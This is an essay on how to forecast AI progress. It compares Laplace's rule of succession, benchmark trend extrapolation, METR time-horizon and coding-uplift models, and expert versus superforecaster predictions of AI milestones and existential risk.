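As of 2022, no AI system had performed at the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4.3% chance of success by 2025 if we count 66 years without success from 1956, when AI got its name, but a 50% chance if we count only the two years from 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. The rule gives no basis for choosing the starting year, just as ignorance about the size of a factory's cubes gives no basis for choosing whether to spread probability evenly over their lengths or their volumes.

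Comparable benchmarks are a better guide. A commenter on Steinhardt's first results noted that the best score on LAMBADA, a language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The increase on MATH was almost the same. One precedent isn't enough to establish a base rate, so the commenter proposed plotting scores on many benchmarks from their release onward.

The most common approach is to extend past trends. In its favor, neither individual participants nor their combined median forecast clearly beat simple trend extrapolation on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. Forecasters who expected recent AI trends to change have also often been wrong. Todd explains that progress had sped up after 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he set many forecasts about halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster trend continued.

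The LEAP panel seems to have expected a slowdown too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but not eight hours until 2030. That is a little more than one doubling within months, then a little more than one in the next three years or so. Todd dates the first three-hour result to April 2026.

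Trends have weaknesses as evidence, however. Extrapolation did well in the tournament partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and an unprecedented capability may fit neither description. Forecasters also have to decide on the shape of the trend. Todd says he had overlooked that, on the curve benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

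A benchmark may not measure the capability in question either. Lifland and his coauthors wanted to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They had relied on METR's time horizon, but it is unclear what horizon, if any, corresponds to that point. In August 2026 they added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's median values, uplift starts at 2, its excess over one doubles every five months, and the milestone comes at 20:

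months needed = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21

This gives May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. If current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. All three methods gave him similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But all three assume that recent growth will continue, so their agreement isn't evidence that it will.

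By November the group expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the probability of this outcome at somewhat under 50%. He warned that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly shift the predicted date.

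There is no trend to extend for the most extreme outcomes, such as human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a subject where feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't made up for this, because in the 2022 tournament it had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters.

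More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.
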